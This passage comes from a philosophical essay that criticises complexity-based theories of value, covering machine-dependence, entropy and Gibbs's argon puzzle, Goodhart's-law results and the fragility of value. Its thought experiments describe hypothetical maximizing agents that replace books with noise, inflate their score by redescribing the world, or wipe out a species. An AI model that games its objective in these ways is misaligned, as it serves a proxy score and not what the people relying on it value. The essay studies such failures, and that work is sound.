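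| String | K on the ordinary machine | K on the rigged machine |
|---|---|---|
| The million coin tosses *s* | about 1,000,000 | 1 |
| First million binary digits of pi | about 3,000 | about 3,001 |
| One million zeros | about 100 | about 101 |

On the rigged machine, the coin tosses are less complex than the digits of pi and even the zeros. The theorem still holds, because the constant for this pair of machines is about a million bits. The ordinary machine can simulate the rigged one only if its program contains the whole of *s*.

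Grassberger points out that one has to fix the machine before measuring a string's complexity. If everyone could pick the best machine for each string, every string would have a complexity of one bit.

### Looking for a natural machine

The rigged machine is obviously unnatural, and Müller tried to define exactly what makes it so. He noticed that it can imitate the ordinary machine after reading a single bit, while the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to imitate it. Perhaps unnatural machines are the ones that are hard to imitate.

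To test this, he imagined feeding random bits to universal machines. After each bit, a machine treats the rest of its input as some other machine would. For example, after a 1, the rigged machine behaves exactly like the ordinary one. If one of the two possible bits would lead to a machine that isn't universal, the process takes the other bit, so a long series of bits leads from one universal machine to the next. If the share of time the process spent at each machine settled to a fixed value, that value would measure how natural the machine is. One could then average over all machines with these weights and get a complexity that didn't depend on any particular machine.

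The process does not settle down. Müller constructs an endless sequence of machines in which each leads to the next unless a block of random bits consists entirely of zeros. The blocks have one bit, then two, then three, so the chance of never leaving the sequence is at least

1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × … ≈ 0.29.

The process can therefore wander off for ever, and in the long run every individual machine gets a share of zero.

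His other proof uses computable rules that rename strings one for one, such as changing every 0 to 1 and every 1 to 0. Applying such a rule to the output of every universal machine gives the same collection of machines in a different order, with the same links between them. If natural weights existed, a string and its new name would therefore have to be equally probable. Such rules can turn any string into infinitely many others, and infinitely many equal probabilities can't add up to 1 or less unless they are all zero.

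Smaller collections of machines can have stable weights. In Müller's example, every machine resets to a version of one chosen machine whenever a chosen string, say 01, appears in the input. If the string has two bits, that version gets at least a quarter of the total weight. But somebody has to choose the machine and the string. Renaming the outputs of any collection that works gives another that works equally well, so no collection is uniquely natural.

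Müller argues, but does not prove, that every other attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail too. The obvious workaround of preferring the simplest way of naming strings is circular, because how simple a naming rule is depends on the machine used to measure it.

### Turning matter into data

Anyone who encodes a physical object has to choose names for its states. In Müller's example, two people describe a box of gas. One might list the particles' positions first and the other their velocities, and they might use different number formats. A computable rule converts each description into the other, and nothing about the gas makes either one the correct description.

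Most such differences hardly affect the score, but some change it greatly. Suppose one disk holds the library of a million books, with a K of about 500 billion bits, and another of the same size holds coin tosses, with a K of about 4 trillion. A new encoding could match the usual one except that it swaps the names of these two disks. The books would then score 4 trillion bits and the coin tosses 500 billion. An agent that maximizes K would replace the books with the coin tosses under the usual encoding, and do the reverse under the new one. The new encoding is very contrived, since its conversion rule must contain the contents of both disks, but it is just as exact as the usual one.

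Complexity also depends on the coarse-graining, the observer's choice of which states to treat as the same. In classical physics, a particle's position and momentum take three numbers each. If an observer halves the size of the steps in which all six are recorded, describing a gas takes about six more bits per particle, and the halving can continue without limit. Quantum mechanics sets a smallest useful step, which removes this problem for entropy, but it doesn't determine which differences between arrangements should count.

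### Two kinds of argon

The physicist Edwin Jaynes made this point with a puzzle about mixing gases that goes back to Josiah Willard Gibbs in the 1870s. A box has a barrier in the middle and 20 grams of argon on each side, at the same temperature and pressure. Somebody removes the barrier and the gases mix. As far as any chemist can tell, nothing has happened, and putting the barrier back would restore the original state, so the entropy has not changed.

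Now suppose that the two sides hold different kinds of argon, which no existing instrument can tell apart. Later, someone discovers one material that dissolves only the first kind and another that dissolves only the second. A barrier made of either material lets through the kind it dissolves and is pushed by the other kind. With both barriers, an engineer could get up to about 1.7 kilojoules of work from the mixing at room temperature, enough to lift 17 kilograms by ten metres. Simply removing the original barrier wastes this work, so the entropy rises by one bit per atom, or about 6 × 10²³ bits.

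Jaynes holds that both answers are right, because entropy is defined relative to the quantities someone measures and controls, and chemists use different quantities before and after the discovery. McGlynn (2025) recounts Jaynes's distinction between a physical system, which is the box and its atoms, and a thermodynamic system, which also includes the choice of variables. One box can therefore be several thermodynamic systems, each with its own entropy.

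Some physicists deny that entropy depends on what people know. *Gibbs and Boltzmann Entropy in Classical and Quantum Mechanics* (2019) defends Boltzmann's version, which gives an individual system an entropy whatever anyone believes about it. Gibbs's and Boltzmann's versions agree for large systems at equilibrium, but the paper argues that away from equilibrium only Boltzmann's matches the entropy of thermodynamics. This is a serious objection to treating entropy as mere ignorance, but Boltzmann's entropy still depends on a choice of description. His formula counts the arrangements that share a macrostate, and somebody has to decide whether swapping two atoms of different kinds changes the macrostate.

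It makes sense for an engineer to treat entropy as dependent on the available instruments, because the engineer wants to know how much work those instruments can extract. This dependence makes less sense for an agent that maximizes negentropy for its own sake. When chemists discover the new materials, a box of unmixed argon gains 6 × 10²³ bits of negentropy, although the gas has not changed. If negentropy has final value, the discovery has made the box better, even if nobody ever uses it to do work.

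### Patterns and stains

Effective complexity, the length of a description of an object's regularities, also needs an ensemble. Gell-Mann concedes that the choice of features is "to some extent subjective". He says a dry cleaner may regard the stains on a necktie as the regularity and the painted pattern as incidental.

The philosopher James McAllister objected in 2003 that an object has no unique effective complexity, because the set of relevant regularities in it is not unique. Given a century of hourly temperature readings from one town, somebody interested in the climate might count the yearly cycle and a slow warming trend as the pattern and treat everything else as noise. A weather forecaster would include the passage of storms, and an engineer testing the thermometer might care only about its errors. Each of them divides the same readings differently and gets a different effective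 complexity. McAllister concluded that Kolmogorov complexity, which covers all the data, is the better measure of information content.

Defenders of effective complexity accept that an object has no unique score by itself, but argue that it can have one in a given context. A theory or research interest determines which other objects count as similar and which of their shared features count as regular, and the score can then be calculated. They see this dependence on context as an advantage, because the score then also provides information about the investigation, and scientists can use it to compare theories of the same data.

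Defining complexity relative to an observer's interests works well in science, where researchers can state their interests. But a maximizer can't act on such a definition until somebody has chosen the context. Consider a world full of clean, hand-painted ties and another full of plain ties with intricate stains. A maximizer with a designer's interests would prefer the first, and one with a dry cleaner's interests would prefer the second. Both accept the same principle and the same facts, so neither can show that the other is mistaken.

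The exact formula of Ay and colleagues avoids McAllister's objection because it selects the ensemble automatically, but it ranks the library near the bottom. The other version gives a better ranking but depends on people's interests.

### Going faster by changing the frame

A quantity such as complexity can be relative to an observer without being subjective. A passenger walking through a train moves at 5 kilometres an hour relative to the train and perhaps 205 relative to the ground, and neither figure is a matter of opinion. Similarly, once someone has specified the variables, an experiment can check the entropy of the argon.

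Speed is useful in physics even though it is relative, but that doesn't make a relative quantity suitable as a maximand. Someone who wanted to move as fast as possible, without saying relative to what, could stay where they are and measure their speed relative to a distant galaxy. Physicists don't have to decide which frame is right, because whether two trains collide doesn't depend on the frame. But an agent choosing between two worlds has to decide which description is right if the description determines which world is better.

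An agent allowed to choose how the world is described can raise its score without changing the world. An agent maximizing K could leave the library alone and adopt the encoding that gives it 4 trillion bits. One maximizing effective complexity could start counting stains as patterns, and one maximizing entropy could use smaller cells or stop recording some of the variables. This is less harmful than overwriting books, but it is also not what anyone meant by making the universe more complex.

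Integrated information theory is meant to remove the observer's choice of units by searching every way of dividing a system for the one that scores highest, though for brains this search may have no answer. The equivalent for Kolmogorov complexity (K) would be to search all machines for the one that produces a given string from the shortest program, but this would give every string a score of one bit.

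### What the replies rescue

The usual defence of K is that the constant in the invariance theorem hardly matters for long strings. Bédard calls it irrelevant for large enough strings, and Grassberger notes that for infinite sequences the complexity per symbol doesn't depend on the machine. If we allow only machines that an ordinary computer can imitate with a few million bits of instructions, changing the machine can't close the gap of 3.5 trillion bits between the library and the noise. The defence succeeds, but it protects a ranking that puts noise above books, so it is of little use to someone who values complexity.

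The defence works much less well for effective complexity, because the constant is small only relative to large scores, and a large object can have a small score. By the exact formula, the zeros, the coin tosses and the library all score around a hundred bits, even though the library fills 4 trillion bits of storage. A change of machine that shifts each score by up to a few hundred bits could therefore put them in almost any order. Setting a time limit on the programs can give the library a large score that a change of machine would barely affect, but somebody has to choose the limit.

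A different limit applies to how much the choice of machine affects logical depth, the running time of near-shortest programs. Bennett showed that changing the machine alters depth by at most a polynomial in the running time, together with a constant shift in the significance level. Suppose that a change of machine can at most square a depth or reduce it to its square root. An object with a depth of 10⁵⁰ steps then remains deeper than one with a depth of 10¹², because the first can't fall below 10²⁵ and the second can't rise above 10²⁴. An object with a depth of 10⁴⁰ might not remain deeper, because it could fall to 10²⁰. Depth can therefore reliably distinguish a living cell from a crystal if their depths are far enough apart, but it is unlikely to distinguish a great novel from a bad one, because their depths are probably close.

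A rigged machine can also change an object's logical depth. A machine that already contains the Bitcoin blockchain can print it quickly from a one-bit input, so the blockchain is shallow on that machine. Bennett's theorem allows this because the constant shift for such a machine is as large as the blockchain itself. Like the invariance theorem, it is useful only after machines that already contain the object being measured are excluded.

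Of the measures considered so far, the information shared between distant parts of an object depends least on the choice of coarse-graining, because using finer cells doesn't raise it without limit. It comes closest to being a property of the matter itself, but it is also the one that can be increased by breaking glass.

### Fixing the description by convention

Defenders could agree on a standard. They might choose a small universal machine that computer scientists already use, the finest cells that quantum mechanics allows, and a published format for encoding matter. Everyone would then calculate the same scores, and an agent couldn't raise its own score by changing the description. This would solve the practical problem, and science uses many such standards.

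Most conventions are harmless because they don't change how things rank. A table that is longer than another in metres is also longer in feet. Other conventions matter because people need to coordinate. It is better to drive on the left in Britain, but only because everyone else does. A convention about complexity can change which of two worlds ranks higher, and it isn't meant to coordinate people. If a committee had picked a different machine for measuring complexity, some worlds that now count as better would count as worse, although nothing in those worlds would be different. That is hard to accept if complexity makes a world good for its own sake.

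A standard machine is better compared to the voting age. Eighteen is a convention, but a sensible one because it roughly tracks something real, the maturity to make political decisions. Similarly, a standard machine might roughly track a real complexity that no formula captures exactly. But we can explain maturity without mentioning the number 18, and we can criticize a voting age of 40 for tracking maturity badly. A defender of complexity would have to explain what the standard machine tracks without mentioning a machine, and Müller's result suggests that mathematics alone won't provide that explanation. If the machine tracks the structure people notice and care about, then human interests are part of the measure, and Bennett had hoped for an ethics that didn't start from them.

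Another option is to accept only comparisons that hold under every reasonable description. Complexity, like baldness, would then have clear cases and borderline ones, and nobody would need to choose a single machine. This is probably the most defensible position, and many theories of value leave some comparisons open. But it requires at least a rough idea of which descriptions are reasonable, and for effective complexity it would leave most familiar objects unranked. It also gives up the single score that settles every comparison, which is the main attraction of a maximand.

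## Is complexity a sign of value, or value itself?

Even if defenders of complexity agreed on one measure and one way of describing the world, they would still have to show that a high score makes things good. Their main argument, a more general version of the case for logical depth, has three steps:

1. The things people value are complex.
2. Among these things, the more complex ones tend to be more valuable.
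3. The best explanation is that complexity makes them valuable.

Vidal and Delahaye take the second step when they write that a work of art has value in proportion to its structural richness and novelty. They think it would be worst to suppress the scientific theories that took the most well-directed effort to develop.

They also mention a weaker view, on which complexity helps to explain why people value certain things. The difference matters for the third step. People probably evolved a liking for sweetness because ripe fruit is a good source of energy, but few think a meal is better the more calories it has. Similarly, complexity might explain people's tastes without being what makes things good.

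### Cold water, short proofs and tumours

The first step seems to fail for simple pleasures, such as a glass of cold water on a hot day. A defender can answer that the value is in the experience of drinking it, which requires a complex brain. But a toothache also requires a complex brain, so the brain's complexity can't explain why one experience is good and the other bad.

Short proofs are also a difficulty for the view that complexity is itself valuable. Euclid showed in a few lines that there are infinitely many prime numbers. The product of the primes on any finite list, plus 1, has a prime factor that is not on the list. Mathematicians admire this proof more than many longer ones. Nobody would admire a needlessly complicated proof of the same result more, which counts against a defence that might be offered, that Euclid's proof is valuable because it reveals a fact about infinitely many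 numbers.

Parasites, tumours and instruments of torture are problems for the second step. The malaria parasite takes on a series of forms in mosquitoes, human livers and human blood, yet people are trying to eradicate it. The cells of a growing tumour acquire different mutations, which can make the tumour more varied than the healthy tissue around it. An electronic torture device is more complex than a thumbscrew, but its complexity doesn't make it better.

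The natural defence, similar to Bennett's answer about nuclear weapons, is that malaria, cancer and torture destroy more complexity than they contain. This works fairly well for malaria and cancer, though it implies that a surgeon who removes a tumour should count the destruction of its complexity as a small loss. It works less well for torture. Vidal and Delahaye say that hurting people is bad because it makes them less effective and damages their structural richness. Two patients might have the same operation and recover equally well, one with an anaesthetic and the other with a drug that prevents movement and later erases the memory but does nothing for the pain. The damage is the same in both cases, so on this account the pain hardly matters.

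The third step has at least two alternatives. One is that the things people care about, such as thought, friendship and health, need complex machinery. A mechanical clock also needs many parts to keep time, but extra parts don't make it a better clock. The other is that people work longest on things they already want. A cathedral took decades to build because people thought it worth building, so its value explains its complexity.

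These explanations make different predictions about complexity that nobody uses or experiences. In the forum discussion *Complexity based moral values*, a commenter notes that people would respect somebody who enjoyed breaking difficult codes, even if the result was useless. This is some evidence that people value difficulty for its own sake, although the respect is for a person's achievement. Few people would care how many unbroken codes existed on a planet without codebreakers.

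### A world with one thing in it

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the philosopher G. E. Moore proposes separating a thing's own value from its usefulness by imagining that it exists entirely alone and asking whether its existence would still be good. In a related example, he judges that it is better for a beautiful world to exist than a heap of filth, even if nobody will ever see either. He later adds that unseen beauty has negligible value compared with the enjoyment of beauty.

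Applied to complexity, the test compares a universe that contains only a disk of deep, scrambled strings with one that contains only a blank disk. It is hard to see why the first would be better. An uninhabited forest seems more valuable, but it is also alive and beautiful, so it should be compared with lifeless matter that has the same complexity score. If the forest still seems better, the score can't be the reason.

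The test is hard to apply because people struggle to imagine a forest without imagining themselves looking at it. It also assumes that a thing has the same value alone as it has alongside other things. Moore himself held that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values its parts would have outside it. Thomas Hurka's *Two Kinds of Organic Unity* (1998) distinguishes two readings of this principle. On Moore's reading, the parts keep their values and the whole can have an additional value. On the other, which Christine Korsgaard has defended, the parts can change in value when they enter a whole.

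A defender can use the second reading to argue that complexity is worthless on its own but good as part of a conscious life. This is plausible, and it would explain why a varied life seems better than a monotonous one. But it implies that complexity adds no value where nobody is conscious, so an agent could not improve the universe just by making it more complex.

### Two minds with equal scores

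If only complexity has final value, two minds with the same score on every formal measure of complexity are equally good, even if one is content and the other is in agony. An agent that could create just one of them would then have no reason to prefer the contented one, and would rather create the mind in agony than nothing.

The two minds only need equal scores, and many different physical arrangements can share a score. Such a pair could therefore exist even though pain and contentment must differ somehow in the brain. If the mind in agony scored slightly lower, the agent could raise its score by giving it a few more memories. Matching several measures at once would be harder. But nobody has shown that agony always lowers the scores, and unless it does, some minds in agony would score at least as high as some contented ones.

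Another reply is that contentment leads to more complexity later. Vidal and Delahaye cite research suggesting that positive emotions help people build their abilities and relationships. But suppose that each mind exists for an hour and leaves no trace. Contentment then can't lead to later complexity, but it still seems much better than agony. Complexity is therefore very unlikely to be the only thing with final value. It might still be one of several, because if two minds are equally contented, the one with the richer life might be better.

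### Variety and unity

The best-known philosophical precursors of complexity axiologies avoid some of these problems because they require more than complexity. In *Discourse on Metaphysics* (1686), Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz argued that God chose the world that is simplest in its laws and richest in phenomena. He observed that for any set of points scattered at random on paper, some formula will draw a curve through them, but if that formula is extremely complicated, the points count as irregular. This anticipates the main idea of Kolmogorov complexity by almost three centuries.

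Leibniz also requires variety to come from simple laws. This rules out coin tosses and a grammar with billions of arbitrary exceptions, but not the Library of Babel or the output of a pseudorandom generator. Leibniz had a further standard, though, because he thought God's principal aim was the happiness of minds.

Robert Nozick came closer to making a kind of complexity the basis of value. In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), he proposed that things are valuable to the degree that they have "organic unity", or unity in diversity. The blog post *The Moral Problem and Nozick's Theory of Value* (2021) reconstructs his case as an inference to the best explanation. Organic unity is supposed to explain why people prefer paintings that unify varied material, scientific theories that explain varied data, and organisms whose many different parts work together.

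*A Philosophical Investigation of the Myth of Organic Unity* (Wang, 2007) explains that if two things are equally diverse, the more tightly unified one has more organic unity, and if they are equally unified, the more diverse one has more. Nozick contrasts an organic unity, which does something to maintain itself, with a heap, which does not. This adds a requirement that the parts be related to one another, which neither noise nor a list of arbitrary exceptions can satisfy.

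Nozick also addresses organized evil. He denies that a concentration camp has intrinsic value, even if it is highly organized, because it aims to destroy organic unity. He treats disvalue as a force opposed to value, not just as its absence. Complexity alone has no such opposite. But Nozick's account can explain why agony is bad only if agony makes a mind less unified. Severe pain does interrupt people's thoughts and plans, but a fit of laughter does too, so interruption alone doesn't make an experience bad.

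Critics have found Nozick's theory too vague to apply. Wang reports Simon Hailwood's objection that Nozick doesn't explain in enough detail how unity and diversity are related, so it is unclear how to compare a tightly unified but plain object with a loosely unified but varied one. *The Moral Problem and Nozick's Theory of Value* also notes that human lives probably differ in organic unity, but rejects ranking people by it.

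Nozick didn't offer organic unity as a maximand. He hoped it would account for 90% of the variation in intrinsic value, and said even 60% would be a significant start. He also believed that organic unity often can't be compared between realms, such as music and animals.

### When a good sign fails

If a measure did account for 90% of the variation in value, whether it was safe to maximize would depend on the remaining 10%. Suppose an agent must choose one of a million things, and the measure scores each by its true value plus an independent error, with values and errors both following bell curves. Let the correlation between measure and value be 0.9, slightly weaker than Nozick hoped for. The highest score is typically about 4.9 standard deviations above average. The true value of the thing with that score is on average 0.9 times as far above average, or 4.4 standard deviations, which is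 close to the 4.9 of the best thing available.

The agent can also fail completely at the same correlation. Suppose the measure is right for every item except one, chosen at random, whose score is too high by 484 standard deviations. The correlation across the million items is still 0.9, but the agent picks the item with the wrong score, whose true value is on average no higher than a random item's.

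Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove more general results of this kind. These results assume that the errors are independent of the true value. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. If the errors are heavy-tailed, with a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value, then as an agent insists on ever higher scores, the expected true value of what it gets falls back to the average, because a huge score most likely comes from a huge error alone. If the errors have light enough tails and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value rises without limit, because a huge score usually needs a high true value as well.

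The independence assumption is unrealistic, as Kwa and colleagues admit. Majka and El-Mhamdi drop it in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) and find that dependence makes no essential difference when both the value and the errors have light tails. They also give an example with heavy-tailed errors in which too much optimization does harm. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) finds that in many simulated environments, pursuing a proxy is likely to help at first and then make things worse.

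Energy rate density is an example of the heavy-tailed case, since a tiny spark can score trillions of times as high as a brain. But a measure can also fail without rare errors, if a worthless use of resources raises the score more than a valuable one does. Suppose an agent has 100 units of energy. Each unit spent on people's lives produces one unit of complexity and one of value, while each unit spent on noise produces two units of complexity and no value. An agent that maximizes total complexity will spend everything on noise, because that scores 200 and spending everything on people scores only 100. If each unit spent on noise produced only 0.9 units of complexity, the agent would spend everything on people.

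This failure could not be predicted from past experience, because complexity and value may have been perfectly correlated if nobody had yet had a reason to make noise. The all-or-nothing result depends on constant yields. If each extra unit of noise added less complexity than the one before, the agent would start spending on people once the yield from noise fell below one.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study a more general trade-off, in which a machine's objective includes only some of the things a person cares about. In one example, a website's designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the variety of content and the community's well-being. The total value is the sum of these four quantities, but limited resources mean that their squares can add up to at most 100. The best result is 5 for each, a total of 20. If the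 machine maximizes only revenue and engagement, and no quantity can fall below zero, those two reach about 7.1 each and the others fall to zero. The total is then about 14.1, or roughly 70% of the best result.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the loss can grow without limit only if two conditions hold. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must eventually reach a state that is either impossible or very bad, and at least one of the omitted things must be able to fall low enough. Welfare plausibly meets the second condition, because misery can be extreme. Maximizing a complexity measure that leaves out welfare could therefore cause a loss much greater than 30%.

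Many people who reject a complexity axiology would still call complexity a useful means. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that rewarding a means even slightly can be dangerous. Suppose an agent earns 1,000 points for reaching a goal but must then wait about 1,000 steps for another chance, so it averages about one point per step. If it also earns 50 points for every step spent at an intermediate stage, it does best by staying at that stage and never reaching the goal.

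All these results assume a true value separate from the measure. They count against maximizing complexity when it is only a sign of that value. Someone who thinks complexity is value itself can reply that the measure has no errors and leaves nothing out.

### Losing one part of value

Yudkowsky's essay *Value is Fragile* challenges that reply by arguing that value has many parts. He claims that a future shaped by goals that don't inherit human values in detail would contain almost nothing worthwhile. In one of his examples, a mind that has nearly all human values but doesn't mind repetition might replay a single excellent experience until the end of time. Another mind values feelings of discovery and love but not real discoveries or real lovers. A third makes real discoveries, but nobody is conscious to enjoy them.

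Arbital's *Complexity of value* supports the claim that value has many parts with a list compiled by the philosopher William Frankena, which includes life, consciousness, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship and a just distribution of goods. According to Arbital, these values don't reduce to one another, even if one often produces another. Freedom often makes people happy, for example, but an agent that cared only about happiness would look for something more effective than freedom, and might fill the world with brains set to maximum happiness.

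The "complexity of value" thesis is that any full description of what people value must be long, not that people value things with long descriptions. If the thesis is right, no short formula for complexity can capture all that people value. In another essay, *In Praise of Boredom*, Yudkowsky names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three things whose loss would remove most of the future's value. A complexity measure might partly substitute for boredom by rewarding variety, but most of the measures include neither sympathy nor consciousness.

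The claim that value is fragile is stronger than the claim that it is complex. The Alignment Forum's entry, also called *Complexity of value*, compares value to a telephone number. Dialling nine of the ten digits correctly doesn't connect you to someone who is 90% like your friend. But values need not work like telephone numbers. In the website example, leaving out two of the four things reduced the total by only 30%, because nothing could fall below zero. Yudkowsky himself says that only some omissions would destroy all the value.

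*Deep Atheism, Existential Optimism, and the Fork in the Fragility of Value* describes a further problem that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith has raised. People's values also differ from one another. If small differences in values lead to worthless futures under extreme optimization, one person's ideal future might be almost worthless to another. Anyone who finds that hard to believe has a reason to think value is less fragile than Yudkowsky claims, or to distrust extreme optimization even of human values.

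The forum post *Fragility of value vs LLMs* objects that language models already seem to capture human values fairly well, and suggests that lightly adjusted models could sensibly judge which worlds are more beautiful. This counts against the idea that machines can't learn human values, but it doesn't show that a simple formula could capture them, because such models have billions of parameters. The post also concedes that unfamiliar situations and deliberately misleading examples remain a problem, and a maximizer would seek out such cases.

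### Accepting the strange maximum

A committed defender can accept all this and still say that a universe of scrambled strings would be better than ours. People have been badly wrong about morality before, and the consequences of a true theory might shock them.

Yudkowsky answers the charge that his view is provincial by saying that he would welcome a galaxy of strange beings with pleasures he couldn't understand, but expects a future that doesn't inherit human values to be dull. This is a good reply to anyone who defends the scrambled strings in the name of open-mindedness, since a disk of them is not an alien civilization. He also argues that any standard for calling a change an improvement would have to be physically present in human brains. This is less convincing, because arithmetic is also present in human brains but isn't about them, and complexity could similarly be valuable whatever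 humans thought of it.

However, the defender still needs human judgements as evidence, because the argument for complexity started from the value people see in books, symphonies and living things. If these judgements count in the argument's favour, the judgement that the scrambled strings are worthless should count against it, unless there is a reason to trust that judgement less.

Self-interest might be such a reason, since the strings would replace us. To remove this bias, suppose we could save only one of two distant planets that no human will ever visit. One is full of life, and the other holds a disk with greater logical depth. Most people would probably save the living planet. A defender could still attribute this choice to a general sympathy for living things, so a better test would leave life out too.

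People who understand the chosen measure could compare pairs of lifeless, useless objects that nobody will ever see. If they consistently preferred the more complex object, that would be some evidence for the defender, and it would be better evidence if the preference grew with understanding. Vidal and Delahaye say that people can learn to appreciate unfamiliar music with effort, and cryptographers might similarly come to appreciate scrambled strings for their own sake. If the preference disappeared once the objects were equally useless and unseen, that would suggest that complexity had only been a sign of other things.

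A defender could dismiss such results and say that complexity is valuable whatever anybody would think on reflection. That position is consistent, but the defender can then no longer use the argument from books and symphonies, and somebody else could claim with as much justification that the universe is better the simpler it is.

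## Repairs: diversity, experience and limits

Most defenders of complexity would rather change their theory than accept a universe full of random strings. They could, for example, require variety or count complexity only where somebody is conscious. Each repair rules out some of the junk that scores well on the simpler measures, but an agent maximizing the repaired measure will look for junk that still qualifies.

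### A diverse forest

Ecologists often measure diversity by counting species or by calculating the Shannon entropy of their proportions. Both methods give ten species of grass the same score as ten very different plants in the same proportions. *Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond* (Leinster and Meckes, 2015) studies a family of measures that also account for how similar the species are. Every pair of species gets a similarity between 0 (nothing in common) and 1 (identical). A species' ordinariness is its expected similarity to an individual picked at random from the community, and diversity is 1 divided by the average ordinariness. Ten equally common species with nothing in common therefore have a diversity of 10.

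The measures differ in how they take the average. For most values of a number *q*, called the order, the formula is

D = (Σ *pᵢ* *oᵢ*^(*q*−1))^(1/(1−*q*)),

where *pᵢ* is the proportion of species *i* and *oᵢ* its ordinariness. Order 0 gives rare species as much importance as common ones, order 2 uses the ordinary average, and at infinite order rare species have no importance.

People who choose different orders can disagree about which of two forests is more diverse. But Leinster and Meckes prove that for any list of species, at least one mixture has the highest diversity at every order, provided that similarity between species is symmetric. The choice of order therefore does not affect the maximum, which is an advantage over measures whose maximum changes with an arbitrary setting.

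However, the maximum can leave a species out. Suppose species A and C are very different, with a similarity of 0.2, and species B has a similarity of 0.8 to each. In equal numbers, A and C each have an ordinariness of (1 + 0.8 + 0.2)/3, or 0.67, and B has 0.87. The average is 0.73, so the diversity of order 2 is 1.36. Without B, A and C in equal numbers each have an ordinariness of (1 + 0.2)/2, or 0.6, and the diversity rises to 1.67. This is the maximum, so an agent maximizing diversity would exterminate B. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) explains that the species that remain at a maximum are all equally ordinary.

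Leinster and Meckes defend such results with the example of a forest of one oak species and ten pine species. Adding an eleventh pine species makes the forest even more dominated by pines, so it is reasonable for diversity to fall, and removing that species must then raise it. They advise anyone who highly values the differences between species to assign low similarities, because maximizing diversity then keeps every species. This is sensible, but someone has to decide how much each difference matters before the formula can rank anything.

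Diversity also depends only on proportions, so if half of a well-mixed forest burns down, its diversity stays the same. In the example, one A and one C would be enough for the maximum score. Multiplying diversity by the number of individuals would fix this, but noise would still score high. If we measure the similarity of two files by the information they share, files of independent coin tosses have almost no similarity, so their diversity is close to the maximum for that number of files. Books in the same language share words and grammar, so they score lower. An agent maximizing diversity would therefore still overwrite the library with noise.

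### Varied lives

Counting only the variety of good lives excludes the coin tosses. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by the philosopher William MacAskill based on joint work with Christian Tarsney, compares two worlds of equal size. In Variety, people lead very good and very different lives. In Homogeneity, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety.

According to most theories of population ethics, Homogeneity is better than Variety. If everyone in Variety became as well off as its best-off person, the world would be better, because some people would gain and nobody would lose. It would then have the same levels of welfare as Homogeneity, and on most theories that makes the two worlds equally good. Homogeneity must therefore be better than the original Variety. MacAskill finds this hard to believe. He points out that few people would choose to relive a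 single perfect experience for ever, even if they could never get bored. In *The Saturation View*, a set of replies to readers, he agrees that valuing varied experiences is not a new idea and points to Yudkowsky's earlier writing.

On the Saturation View, every possible type of experience has a place on a map, with similar types close together. An experience adds its welfare to its own place and a small area around it. A curve that flattens towards a ceiling converts the welfare at each place into value, and the value of the world is the total for good experiences minus the total for bad ones. Suppose welfare *x* at one place is worth *x*/(1 + *x*). Ten identical experiences, each with a welfare of 1, are worth 10/11, or about 0.91, while ten very different ones are worth 10 × 1/2, or 5. Forethought's preferred curve flattens much later, so a second copy of a happy experience would still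 be worth almost as much as the first.

An agent maximizing this value would try to produce every kind of good experience, which is far better than filling disks with random digits. Whether the result is degenerate depends on the map. If experiences count as very different when only the colour of the wallpaper changes, the agent could produce the same moment of bliss with a billion different wallpaper colours. To avoid this, somebody has to draw a map on which wallpaper hardly matters, which means deciding which differences are important, as with the species.

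Forethought openly describes the map as a mathematical structure chosen to give desirable results, and leaves open whether an independent notion of similarity could support it. In a LessWrong discussion of *The Saturation View*, a commenter points out that choosing how to add up value is itself a value judgement. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* makes the deeper objection that nobody could draw the map in advance, because people discover what is worth caring about by living.

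Bad experiences cause a different problem. On the example curve, one person's agony scores −0.5 and a thousand identical agonies score −0.999, so the other 999 together are no worse than the first. With a curve that flattens later, the same problem appears at larger numbers. Forethought admits that some of the view's implications for very bad worlds are hard to accept, but thinks any theory has similar implications unless it lets tiny chances of enormous outcomes dominate every decision. In the forum post *The reified referent*, someone who cares more about reducing suffering than increasing happiness worries that valuing variety encourages a wider range of good and bad experiences when stability might be preferable.

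### Three roles for consciousness

Defenders of complexity could also keep their measure and add consciousness to it. Let C be the amount of complexity in a world, E the amount of consciousness, and *w* a weight. The table shows three ways to combine them.

| Role of consciousness | Value of the world | An easy way to get a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | C if anybody is conscious, otherwise 0 | keep one observer and turn everything else into scrambled strings |
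| Multiplier | C × E | make scrambled strings and simple conscious systems, such as Tononi's grids if they are conscious |
| Separate good | C + *w*E | make whichever of the two is cheaper per point |

A stricter precondition could count only the complexity that somebody experiences. The agent would then need minds to experience its strings, perhaps ones that can perceive long random patterns in full detail and do nothing else.

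None of the three formulas distinguishes a contented observer from one in agony. They need a further term H, positive for good experiences and negative for bad ones. If the value is C × H, where C is the complexity of the mind having the experience, the agony of an animal whose mind is a hundredth as complex as a person's is only a hundredth as bad, even if it hurts just as much. If the value is C + H, enough scrambled strings can make up for any amount of agony. Replacing C with a constant removes both problems, but the formula then measures only welfare.

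In *Valuing Diversity*, Livermore (2024) holds that only worlds with subjective experience matter morally, so he sees no moral difference between Moore's beautiful and ugly uninhabited worlds. Among worlds that contain experience, he counts diversity of experience as a separate good, alongside the amount of well-being and how fairly it is distributed.

Livermore's main example is a society that sends frozen embryos to distant stars, where robots will raise them in colonies of about a million people. The society can build more colonies if they all start with the same million genomes, but life in them will then be very similar. Livermore assumes that the larger number of colonies outweighs the greater risk that a single problem destroys all of them, and that the colonists don't mind having near-copies elsewhere. The similar colonies therefore have more well-being in total, but he thinks that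 having fewer, different colonies is preferable in one respect, because they contain a greater variety of experience.

The example supports variety among lives worth living. But Livermore's principle covers variety of experience in general, so inventing a new form of pain would also add some value. He keeps well-being as a separate criterion that could outweigh this value, but he leaves open how to balance the two. That balance can affect practical decisions, such as whether to interfere with predators to reduce animal suffering. Livermore suggests that diversity can help justify leaving them alone, but someone who gave diversity less weight might choose to interfere.

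### Complexity that does some good

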